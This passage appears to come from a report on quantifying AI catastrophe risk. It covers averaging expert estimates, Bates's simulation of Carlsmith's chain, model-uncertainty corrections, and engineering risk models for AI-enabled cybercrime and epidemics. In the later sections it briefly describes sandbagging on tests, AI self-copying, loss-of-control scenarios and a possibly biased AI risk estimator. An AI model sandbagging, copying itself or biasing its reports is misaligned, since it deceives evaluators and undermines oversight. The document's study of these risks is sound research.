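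In 2026, research on loss of control has moved towards measuring the conditions for individual steps. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) assesses 13 leading language models on factors such as their capabilities, whether their objectives diverge from people's, and how far control over them has weakened. It multiplies the factor scores, so a model that scores near zero on one factor gets a low total however high the others are. In validation, the total correlated with loss-of-control risk at 0.57 across models and scenarios, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. The total measures how close a model is to conditions in which loss of control could emerge, so a total of 0.2 would not mean a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

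*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that assessing loss-of-control risk is still much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates studies of relevant AI properties on whether they measure what they are meant to, cover it adequately, and apply outside the laboratory. It then combines the ratings into judgements of plausibility rather than percentages. It finds the evidence suggestive but weak, and attributes the weakness to AI evaluation being immature, not to the risk being low.

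## Combining estimates and drawing error bars

Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave overall estimates ranging from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. Using these estimates in a decision requires combining them into one number and showing how uncertain that number is. The choice of method can change the number by a factor of ten, even when the evidence about AI stays the same.

### Three ways to average

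Suppose five people put the probability that AI kills everyone this century at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60 per cent. The median is 5 per cent and the mean is 17.2 per cent. The five probabilities correspond to odds of 1/999, 1/99, 1/19, 1/4 and 3/2. The geometric mean of these odds is the fifth root of their product, about 1 to 22, which is a probability of 4.4 per cent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so some writers call this log-odds averaging.

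The table shows how each average responds when one person's estimate becomes more extreme.

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five estimates | 5% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a billion | 5% | 17.2% | 0.3% |
| Highest rises from 60% to 99% | 5% | 25.0% | 9.6% |

The median is useful because one careless or extreme answer cannot move it far. If the person at 60 per cent misread the question, the median is still 5 per cent. But it also stays at 5 per cent if that person has excellent reasons for raising their estimate to 99 per cent.

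The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers in both directions. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compares a pair of estimates of 1 and 10 per cent with a pair of 0.1 and 10 per cent. The arithmetic mean is nearly the same for both pairs (5.5 and 5.05 per cent), although one estimate is ten times lower in the second. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2 to 1.0 per cent.

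The geometric mean of odds also gives the same answer whether people average before or after updating on new evidence, provided they all update by the same factor. If all five people multiply their odds by four after seeing a laboratory result, it rises from 4.4 to 15.5 per cent in either order. The order does matter for the ordinary mean. Updating the mean of 17.2 per cent gives 45 per cent, but averaging the five updated estimates gives 31 per cent. The 45 per cent is correct for someone who treats each person as possibly right, because the result should also shift trust towards the pessimists, who thought that result more likely.

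*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that the usual argument for log-odds averaging assumes independent, well-calibrated judgements. AI risk estimates fit these assumptions poorly, because many of the people in Aird's database had talked to one another and nobody can check their calibration on extinction.

Answers of exactly 0 or 100 per cent cause a problem, since a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Adamczewski had this problem with the AI Impacts data on when machines will be able to do all human work, where for nearly every year some respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Replacing the extreme values with milder ones avoids the problem, but the result then depends largely on the cut-off chosen. Adamczewski used the median instead, but had "very low" confidence that this was better than the mean.

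Forecasting records on ordinary questions slightly favour the geometric mean of odds. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score was 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), however, averaging the log odds of repeated forecasts by an AI system did not consistently beat averaging the probabilities.

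### Why an expected value uses the mean

A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends the mean with an example in which three experts assess three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50 per cent to a different event and 25 per cent to each of the others. The mean probability of each event is a third, so the total is 100 per cent. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5 per cent, and these figures add up to only 97.5 per cent. Rescaling them would correct the total, but the probability of one event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

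For decisions, the reasoning about the minister's two advisers carries over to five people. Equal trust gives each of them a one-in-five chance of being right, so if AI would kill all 8.3 billion people, the expected loss is the average of the five people's expected losses:

(0.001 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60) / 5 × 8.3 billion ≈ 1.43 billion lives.

The expected loss is the mean probability multiplied by the stakes. Using the median instead would give 415 million, and using the geometric mean of odds would give about 363 million. Both figures leave out most of the loss that would follow if the person at 60 per cent were right.

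That person's estimate makes up 70 per cent of the total, so giving all five people equal weight needs to be justified. Halving that person's weight and sharing the difference among the other four lowers the mean from 17.2 to 11.9 per cent. A decision-maker who thinks 60 per cent is unreasonable should say so and reduce the weight, which is more transparent than choosing a type of average that gives a lower figure.

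Sometimes no average of the estimates is right, because the experts have different evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50 per cent, collect independent evidence, and end at 25 per cent. Each has found evidence that counts three to one against the event. Together their evidence counts nine to one against it, so the combined estimate should be 10 per cent, lower than either expert's. If both had started at 10 per cent and risen to 25, the combined estimate should be 50 per cent. Combining estimates properly therefore requires knowing how each expert reached theirs and how much of their evidence they share.

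### Ranges on the inputs of a model

A model such as Carlsmith's has several uncertain inputs. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates how widely the result could vary because of them. A computer draws a value for each input at random from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how much this can matter. The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of a civilisation at each one suggests we should have neighbours, yet nobody has found any. In the paper's simplified version, the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. With 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of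 an empty galaxy.

When Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty in 21.45 per cent of the simulations. The average number of civilisations was still 100, because a few draws with high values for every factor produced tens of thousands. Many draws included one or two very low factors and produced almost none, so an empty sky is unsurprising despite the high average.

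Sandberg and colleagues then applied the method to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven quantities, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets that develop life. Published answers range from 0.0003 to 100 million. They repeatedly drew a value for each quantity at random from its published estimates and multiplied the values. The mean of the results was 53 million civilisations, but there was a 30 per cent chance of fewer than one. With their own, wider ranges, the mean was 27 million and the chance of fewer than one was 52 per cent. Most of that chance came from one input, the rate at which life begins, which they treated as uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude.

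### Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's model

In 2022 Bates applied the method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts online as Froolow, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund had put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if AGI is developed, and considered 3 per cent low enough to change its plans.

Bates adapted Carlsmith's chain to the contest question by assuming that AGI exists, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI. Forty-two readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten answered a questionnaire about the six steps, and 14 described themselves as experts to some degree.

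| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately sets AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The damage grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
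| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Direct answer to the whole question** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

Each average is a geometric mean of odds. Bates changed answers of 0 and 100 per cent to 1 and 99 per cent to make the calculation possible. The experts and the other respondents differed mainly on whether an AI system that had begun to do damage would go on to disempower humanity.

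For the simulation, Bates picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty were 50 per cent or more. The mean was 9.65 per cent. The geometric mean of odds, which became the essay's headline figure, was 1.6 per cent. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent.

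Most of the risk lies in the minority of dangerous worlds. The 51 per cent of simulations with a result below 3 per cent can contribute at most about 1.5 of the 9.65 percentage points, so the other 49 per cent must supply at least 84 per cent. The most dangerous twentieth alone supplies at least 2.5 points, about a quarter of the risk. Bates concludes that funders should prepare separate plans for a safe world and a dangerous one, and spend more on finding out which is real, rather than prepare for a middling risk that may not exist.

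The headline figure is harder to defend. Someone who believes that the simulated worlds are equally likely should put the probability of catastrophe at their mean, 9.65 per cent. One reader gave the example of a fair coin that decides whether a second coin has a 99 or a 1 per cent chance of heads. The second coin has a 50 per cent chance overall, and the wide spread between the two possibilities does not change that. Bates replied that there were reasonable arguments for either average, but weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, and added that any single figure hides the distribution, which was the essay's real subject.

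The fall from 18.7 to 9.65 per cent also comes from a change of average rather than from the simulation. Another reader pointed out that if the steps are independent, the mean of the results must equal the product of the six ordinary means, which Bates calculated as 9.74 per cent. The 18.7 is higher because it multiplies geometric means of odds, which answers close to 100 per cent pull upwards. So the essay moves from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent largely by changing which average it takes, and at what point.

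Other readers questioned the data and the structure of the model. One asked how much the result depended on a few very low answers. When Bates dropped the top and bottom tenth of the answers, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7 per cent, and Bates called this an important limitation that the essay had overlooked. Several repeated the objection that a chain leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Bates answered that the literature contained only one suitable model, and that people who believe in many routes should publish their own. That is a fair challenge to critics, but the result still does not cover routes outside the model.

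Bates also repeated the exercise with figures from Carlsmith and the reviewers, and with a shorter chain that merged some of the steps. The results still clustered at the low end, so the survey alone did not produce the pattern. However, both checks also assume that the steps are independent.

### Spread and dependence

The independence assumption was the objection that Bates considered strongest. A small example shows why. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each has a probability of either 10 or 90 per cent, with equal chance. If the two are independent, the four combinations are equally likely, and the products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Their mean is

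(1 + 9 + 9 + 81) / 4 = 25 per cent.

Two steps known to be exactly 50 per cent each would also give 25 per cent. The spread leaves the mean unchanged but lowers the typical result, since three of the four combinations are below 10 per cent.

Now suppose the steps move together, so that both are 10 per cent or both are 90 per cent. The product is then 1 or 81 per cent, with a mean of 41 per cent. If they move in opposite directions, the product is always 9 per cent. In general, the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how strongly the two quantities vary together. Here the covariance is 0.16 when the steps move together, zero when they are independent, and −0.16 when they move in opposite directions.

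The example of careless and careful worlds has this kind of dependence, since the failures tend to happen together. One reader of Bates's essay imagined two people, one who gives each of the six steps a probability of 10 per cent and another who gives each 99 per cent. Their overall estimates are one in a million and about 94 per cent, with a mean of 47 per cent. Bates's method of mixing answers step by step lowers the mean to 2.6 per cent, because almost every simulated person combines some of the optimist's answers with some of the pessimist's.

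Bates replied that the respondents' answers were not strongly correlated. The correlations that did appear mostly involved the alignment step, and merging steps in the shorter chain hardly changed the geometric mean of odds. A more direct check, multiplying each respondent's own six answers without mixing people, gave a mean of 17.3 per cent and a geometric mean of odds of 2.3 per cent. Mixing people had therefore cut the mean by more than 40 per cent. Bates judged this difference neither obviously negligible nor large enough to invalidate the approach. It is large for an expected-value calculation, however, since 17.3 per cent is close to the 18.7 per cent that the essay was meant to correct.

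A person's answers might move together because the quantities being estimated are related, which is a reason to keep each person's answers intact. They might also move together because the person is cheerful or gloomy about everything, in which case mixing answers from different people removes an error. A survey cannot show which is happening. Sandberg and colleagues also treated their factors as independent, and found that the two kinds of dependence they tested had only a modest effect.

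Their result about empty galaxies does not carry over to AI for another reason. The Fermi question is about the chance of no alien civilisations among 100 billion stars, which depends heavily on the spread. A catastrophe on one planet is a single draw, so only the mean matters. The spread would matter again if humanity faced the same danger many times. Suppose companies release 100 AI systems, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. The chance of catastrophe is then 63 per cent. Now suppose it is equally likely that all 100 systems are perfectly safe or that all carry a 2 per cent risk. The average risk per system is still 1 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 43 per cent. A calculation like this has to find the chance of catastrophe at each possible level of risk before averaging.

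### The chance that the argument is wrong

A simulation varies a model's inputs, but the model itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, begin with a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report actually gives is the probability *if its argument is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound,

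P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be just one in a thousand even if it were. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

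One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of medical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Hospitals give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

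To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues split the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the chances that each is good enough for the purpose. For an argument about AI, someone might give the theory (say, that capable systems tend to seek power) a 90 per cent chance, the model built on it 80 per cent, and the arithmetic 99 per cent. The argument would then have a 71 per cent chance of being sound.

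With those invented figures, an argument that yields 5 per cent, as Carlsmith's does, gives an overall probability of 4.1 per cent if the risk when the argument fails is 2 per cent, and 9.3 per cent if that risk is 20 per cent. The adjustment is at most a factor of two because 5 per cent is already in the range that people consider when they have no good argument. Much lower estimates can change far more. David Thorstad's figure for Carlsmith's chain was about one in five million. A reader who thinks the reasoning behind it has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and would then fall back on Carlsmith's 5 per cent, should estimate about one in 2,000, which is 2,500 times higher. The adjustment applies only to a number taken directly from an argument. If Thorstad had already allowed for being wrong, adjusting again would count the same doubt twice.

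The formula also lowers very high estimates. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is badly flawed, and the election is a coin toss in that case, the incumbent's chance of losing is about 0.5 per cent, more than five million times the model's figure.

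Some people are similarly confident of doom. Suppose an argument makes catastrophe 99 per cent certain, and the risk is 20 per cent if the argument fails. With a 71 per cent chance that the argument is sound, the overall probability is 76 per cent. For that probability to stay above 95 per cent, the argument's supporters must be about 95 per cent sure that its theory, model and reasoning all hold. The adjusted figure is still high, since refuting an argument for doom does not show that AI is safe. Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the room for error, so two separate arguments support a confident pessimist or optimist better than one longer argument.

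### What an error bar on a probability is for

Adamczewski's summary of the AI Impacts forecasts separates the median expert's uncertainty about when machines could do all human work from the disagreement among experts. The combined forecast, which represents the median expert, gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts' own estimates for 2048 ranged from 1 to 60 per cent.

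Neither range changes today's expected value, but a range helps to show how much further research is worth. Suppose a government puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent, and a measure would halve it but do as much harm as 100 million deaths. Acting now would save 0.025 × 8.3 billion, or 207.5 million, lives in expectation, a net gain of 107.5 million. Suppose also that a research project would reveal whether the true figure is 0.1 or 9.9 per cent, which the government considers equally likely. At 0.1 per cent, the measure would save only about 4 million lives, and the government would drop it. At 9.9 per cent, the net gain would be 311 million lives. The average of zero and 311 million is about 155 million, 48 million more than the net gain from acting now, so the research is worth up to that many lives, provided that waiting for it does not add to the danger.

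The research project would be worth nothing if the government were certain that no research could change its 5 per cent estimate. It would also be worth nothing if the measure cost the equivalent of only a million deaths, because the government would then adopt it whether the probability was 0.1 or 9.9 per cent. An error bar therefore matters for research when its two ends support different decisions and someone has a realistic way to narrow it.

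That last condition is hard to meet for AI. The best question from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration would have closed only about 5 per cent of the typical gap between sceptics and concerned participants. Another way to choose questions is to compare the steps of the low-risk worlds in Bates's simulations with those of the high-risk ones. But the most informative question differs between two versions of the essay: in one it is how difficult alignment is, and in the other it is whether people can stop an AI system that already has substantial resources.

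Some philosophers and economists go further and replace the single probability with a range. On this view, called imprecise probability, a person with little evidence should not have to choose between 1 and 10 per cent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates the idea with someone who would pay up to $1 for a ticket worth $100 if an event happens, and up to $90 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. If the first ticket is priced between $1 and $10, this person will neither buy nor sell it. One sensible reason to refuse is that whoever offers the bet may know something this person doesn't.

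The standard objection is that such a person can miss a guaranteed profit. They would refuse the first ticket at $5 and the second at $94, even though the two together cost $99 and pay $100 whatever happens. Defenders can reply that anyone who saw both offers at once would buy the pair. If the offers come separately, the person has to remember the first one and plan for the second, which someone with a single probability would not need to do.

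Acting on a range also requires a rule for choosing between options, and different rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a government will say only that the risk of extinction from AI is between 0.1 and 10 per cent, and is considering a measure that would halve the risk but do harm as bad as 50 million deaths. Without the measure, the expected loss is between 8.3 million and 830 million lives. With it, the expected loss, including that harm, is between about 54 million and 465 million.

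- A worst-case rule, which economists call maximin expected utility, compares 830 million with 465 million and adopts the measure.
- A rule that departs from the status quo only when a change is better across the whole range rejects it, because at 0.1 per cent the measure does more harm than good.
- A permissive rule allows either choice, since each is best for some probability in the range.
- An expected-value calculation with the midpoint, about 5 per cent, adopts the measure.

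Under the worst-case rule, the highest estimate alone determines the decision. If the measure cost the equivalent of 300 million deaths, it would be worthwhile only at a risk above 7.2 per cent. A government following the rule would adopt it even if one adviser put the risk at 10 per cent and nearly all the others put it at 1 per cent.

Caution can also favor adopting or rejecting a safety measure. Bates mentions the possibility that people slow AI down and then die in a pandemic that AI could have helped to cure. If the measure that costs 50 million might add to the risk of extinction from other causes, its worst case gets worse. If it could add more than about 4.4 percentage points, the worst-case rule rejects the measure, even though the estimates of the danger from AI haven't changed.

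## Engineering models of large-scale AI harm

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the chance of disasters that have rarely or never happened, and they start from smaller failures. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure how reliable they are, even at plants that have never had a meltdown. Probabilistic risk assessment combines such measurements into an estimate of the chance of a major accident. Several research groups have recently tried a similar approach to estimating the harm that people could do with AI.

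### Probabilistic risk assessment

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches wherever a safety system or operator might succeed or fail. Each path through the event tree is a scenario with its own frequency and consequences.

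Suppose the main cooling pipe of a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years on average. Emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the core melts. The containment building fails in one meltdown out of ten. A contained meltdown costs $2 billion, and a release of radioactive material costs $200 billion. The expected loss per year is

0.001 × 0.01 × (0.9 × $2 billion + 0.1 × $200 billion) = $218,000.

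The release is nine times rarer than the contained meltdown, but it accounts for 92 per cent of the expected loss. If engineers know only that emergency cooling fails between one time in 1,000 and one time in 20, the expected loss lies between $21,800 and $1.09 million. Real assessments have many uncertain inputs, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to calculate how all the ranges together affect the result. They also need expert judgement where there are too few records. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) mentions an assessment of five American nuclear plants for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

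A regulator can compare a risk model's result with a limit. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI companies have mostly set limits on capability instead, promising extra safeguards once a model does well enough on certain tests. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a capability score is only an input to a risk model, because the harm also depends on who uses the AI, against whom, and what defences they meet.

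### The 2025 method for AI

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for turning a capability score into an expected loss. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, developed the method on cybercrime, which has a long record of past attacks.

Murray and colleagues began by defining scenarios by attacker, target and type of attack, which gave 560 combinations for cybercrime. They removed implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured those that have been common in the past. The remaining nine range from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

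Next they break each scenario into four quantities, whose product is the expected damage per year. The figures in this table are invented.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attempt the attack | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$10 million** | **$23.8 million** |

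No single quantity rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than doubles. The chance of success is itself calculated from a chain of conditional steps, like Carlsmith's. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most, but a detailed chain may leave out routes that an expert would allow for in a single overall estimate.

The third step is to fill in the column without AI, using past frequencies, case studies and incident reports. An outside specialist then reviews the figures. To test this review, the team sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. Even careful review can't make up for poor records, however. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, surveys 27 estimates of what cybercrime costs the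 world and warns that security companies may have inflated many of the best-known ones for commercial reasons. If the baseline damage per attack is double the true value in both columns, the ratio between them is still right, but the extra damage in dollars is also doubled.

To measure what an AI system can do, the team then uses two benchmarks of computer-security tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and ranks the tasks by difficulty. A benchmark is useful here only while the best systems still fail much of it, because a test that every new model passes can't be used to compare them.

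In the fifth step, experts translate benchmark results into the four quantities. For each quantity, and for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they suppose that this is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve and that the attackers have full access to the system. They then give four answers:

- the lowest plausible value;
- the highest plausible value;
- their best guess;
- their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits.

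An expert might say that the chance of success is at least 4 per cent, at most 15 and most likely 6, and that they are 80 per cent confident in that range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence and comes from the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts answer alone, discuss their reasons in a meeting led by superforecasters, and then answer alone again.

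Experts asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which can be far below the mean. For quantities without a natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues fit a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the damage from an attack is most likely $200,000 but could range from $100,000 to $3.1 million, the mean is about $667,000. Multiplying the most likely values would therefore understate the expected damage.

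The last step is a simulation in which each run picks one expert at random, draws all the quantities from that expert's ranges and multiplies them. This keeps each expert's answers together, unlike Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's chain, but it still leaves out links between the quantities. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about the approach, pointed out that a very profitable attack would attract many more attackers, and that defenders who lost a lot of money would improve their defences. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

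### What the cybercrime models found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. With the best AI systems of autumn 2025, the simulated expected damage was above the baseline in seven scenarios and rose most, proportionally, for invoice fraud by amateurs.

Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The team approached 43 specialists and nine accepted. For all nine scenarios, it also gave a language model descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and had it answer as each one. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the humans', but their estimates of the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply together,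 and the humans' estimate of the total increase was in places more than ten times as large. The humans' mean was also above the top of its error bar, because a small share of very bad outcomes accounted for so much of the expected loss.

The expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and cutting off the high end of a skewed range lowers its mean even if the best guess stays the same. Part of the apparent reduction is therefore an artefact of the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

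*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a separate survey of experts on the damage, in dollars, from programs that spread from machine to machine. If AI systems able to help with such attacks became widely available, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm causes $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple. The median estimate of total expected damage would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small and the uncertainty high.

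### AI and epidemics

Estimates for biology rely more on judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident data, whereas biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have not occurred. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, instead of multiplying quantities along a chain. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives these medians for the experts.

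| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic genetic material screen customers and orders. They removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. Since the epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, this reduction saves at least 850 expected lives a year, and more if such epidemics tend to kill far more than 100,000.

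Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Anyone who held the median views in the table should then have raised their estimate from 0.3 per cent towards 1.5 per cent. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 forecasters, in which the median for a similar event was still 0.3 per cent. The two panels may have had different members, or people may not update as their conditional forecasts imply. The middle half of the later answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200.

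The later survey accompanied a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted a set of basic tasks, some with the internet only and some with language models as well. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. In fact, 6.6 per cent of the internet group and 5.2 per cent of the AI group did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters made the most accurate predictions and virologists the least accurate. After seeing the results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

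Forecasters had thus underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people with laboratory work. The trial tested novices using mid-2025 models, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists or newer systems. Respondents expected the outbreak risk to rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

### Limits that the researchers name

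Jackson and colleagues' report draws on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The first open problem it lists is data. Participants thought benchmarks indicate that a capability exists but don't measure how often people would use it or how much damage would follow, and the laboratory trial shows how wide that gap can be. Incident records seldom include what part AI played. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, researchers will also no longer be able to observe a world without it, which they need to estimate the baseline.

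Experts could fill some of the gap, but few people know both AI and a field such as virology well, and their time is expensive. One cybercrime scenario requires about 50 sets of answers from each expert and up to a month of part-time work. The workshop did not settle whether superforecasters could replace specialists on such technical questions.

Language models could answer thousands of questions cheaply, and the participants wanted to know whether they were good enough. In tests by Lorenz and Fritz, simulated panels predicted AI systems' scores on three security benchmarks with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 for the two most advanced models tested, and agreed with human panels on most quantities in three earlier studies. The simulated and human panels differed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. The ranges the simulated panels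 gave for benchmark scores contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a test score is also easier than predicting damage. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because an AI system would be helping to estimate how dangerous AI systems are, and a more capable one might have reasons to bias the answer.

More detail does not necessarily make a model more accurate. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten has 45. Most current models treat all the quantities as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Models also tend to describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders adapt. Each model covers only the scenarios its builders thought of, so several participants saw the totals as lower bounds,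 which makes them a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

Workshop participants favoured building several models and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Two models may give different dollar estimates of the damage but still rank three safeguards in the same order, which is enough for someone choosing a safeguard.

### Extinction and loss of control

Ordinary cybercrime suits this method because it happens repeatedly and each attack does limited damage. If a model assumes 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, it predicts 50 successes, and chance variation would usually leave the actual number between about 43 and 57. If 150 attacks succeed, something in the model is wrong, and its builders can look for the mistake. An insurer or a government can also plan around the average, because the actual loss will be close to it in most years.

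This breaks down as the harm becomes rarer and larger. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and the other one costs $10 billion. The mean is about $11 million, but a record of 200 attacks has an 82 per cent chance of including no $10 billion attacks, and someone relying on such a record would estimate the mean at $1 million. Murray and colleagues say their method probably understates risk when damage is distributed like this, because experts give ranges for the mean and find extreme cases hard to judge. They recommend modelling those cases separately. A model of extinction deals only with the extreme case, and nobody would survive to correct the model using the outcome.

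There is also no baseline to multiply. If the yearly number of attempts without AI is zero, a tenfold increase is still zero, so someone has to choose the new number directly. Murray and colleagues recognise this difficulty for new types of attack, and note that scenarios in which people lose control of AI have no baseline in the usual sense.

Loss of control also undermines the measurements. Murray and colleagues mention sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They expect that the chance of such underestimation would outweigh every other input if modellers included it. Ord and colleagues' formula for a flawed argument applies here too. If a model puts the yearly risk at 0.01 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests are badly misleading and the risk is really 2 per cent, the overall risk is about 0.11 per cent. Almost all of that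 comes from the 5 per cent and 2 per cent figures, which no benchmark can supply.

Murray and colleagues nevertheless expect their method to extend to loss of control, because such a scenario also has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, but they have tested it in depth only on cybercrime. Dividing a loss-of-control scenario into detailed steps could still show which ones researchers can measure, such as whether an AI system can copy itself to another computer. The figures for most of the other steps would be expert opinion, as they are in Carlsmith's estimate, so the simulation would make the result more precise without adding evidence.

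Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against the events they consider unacceptable. Engineers can give such guarantees because people designed the parts and know how they work. Developers train AI systems instead of assembling them from understood parts, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems whose safety could be proved.

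## Expected value when future generations count

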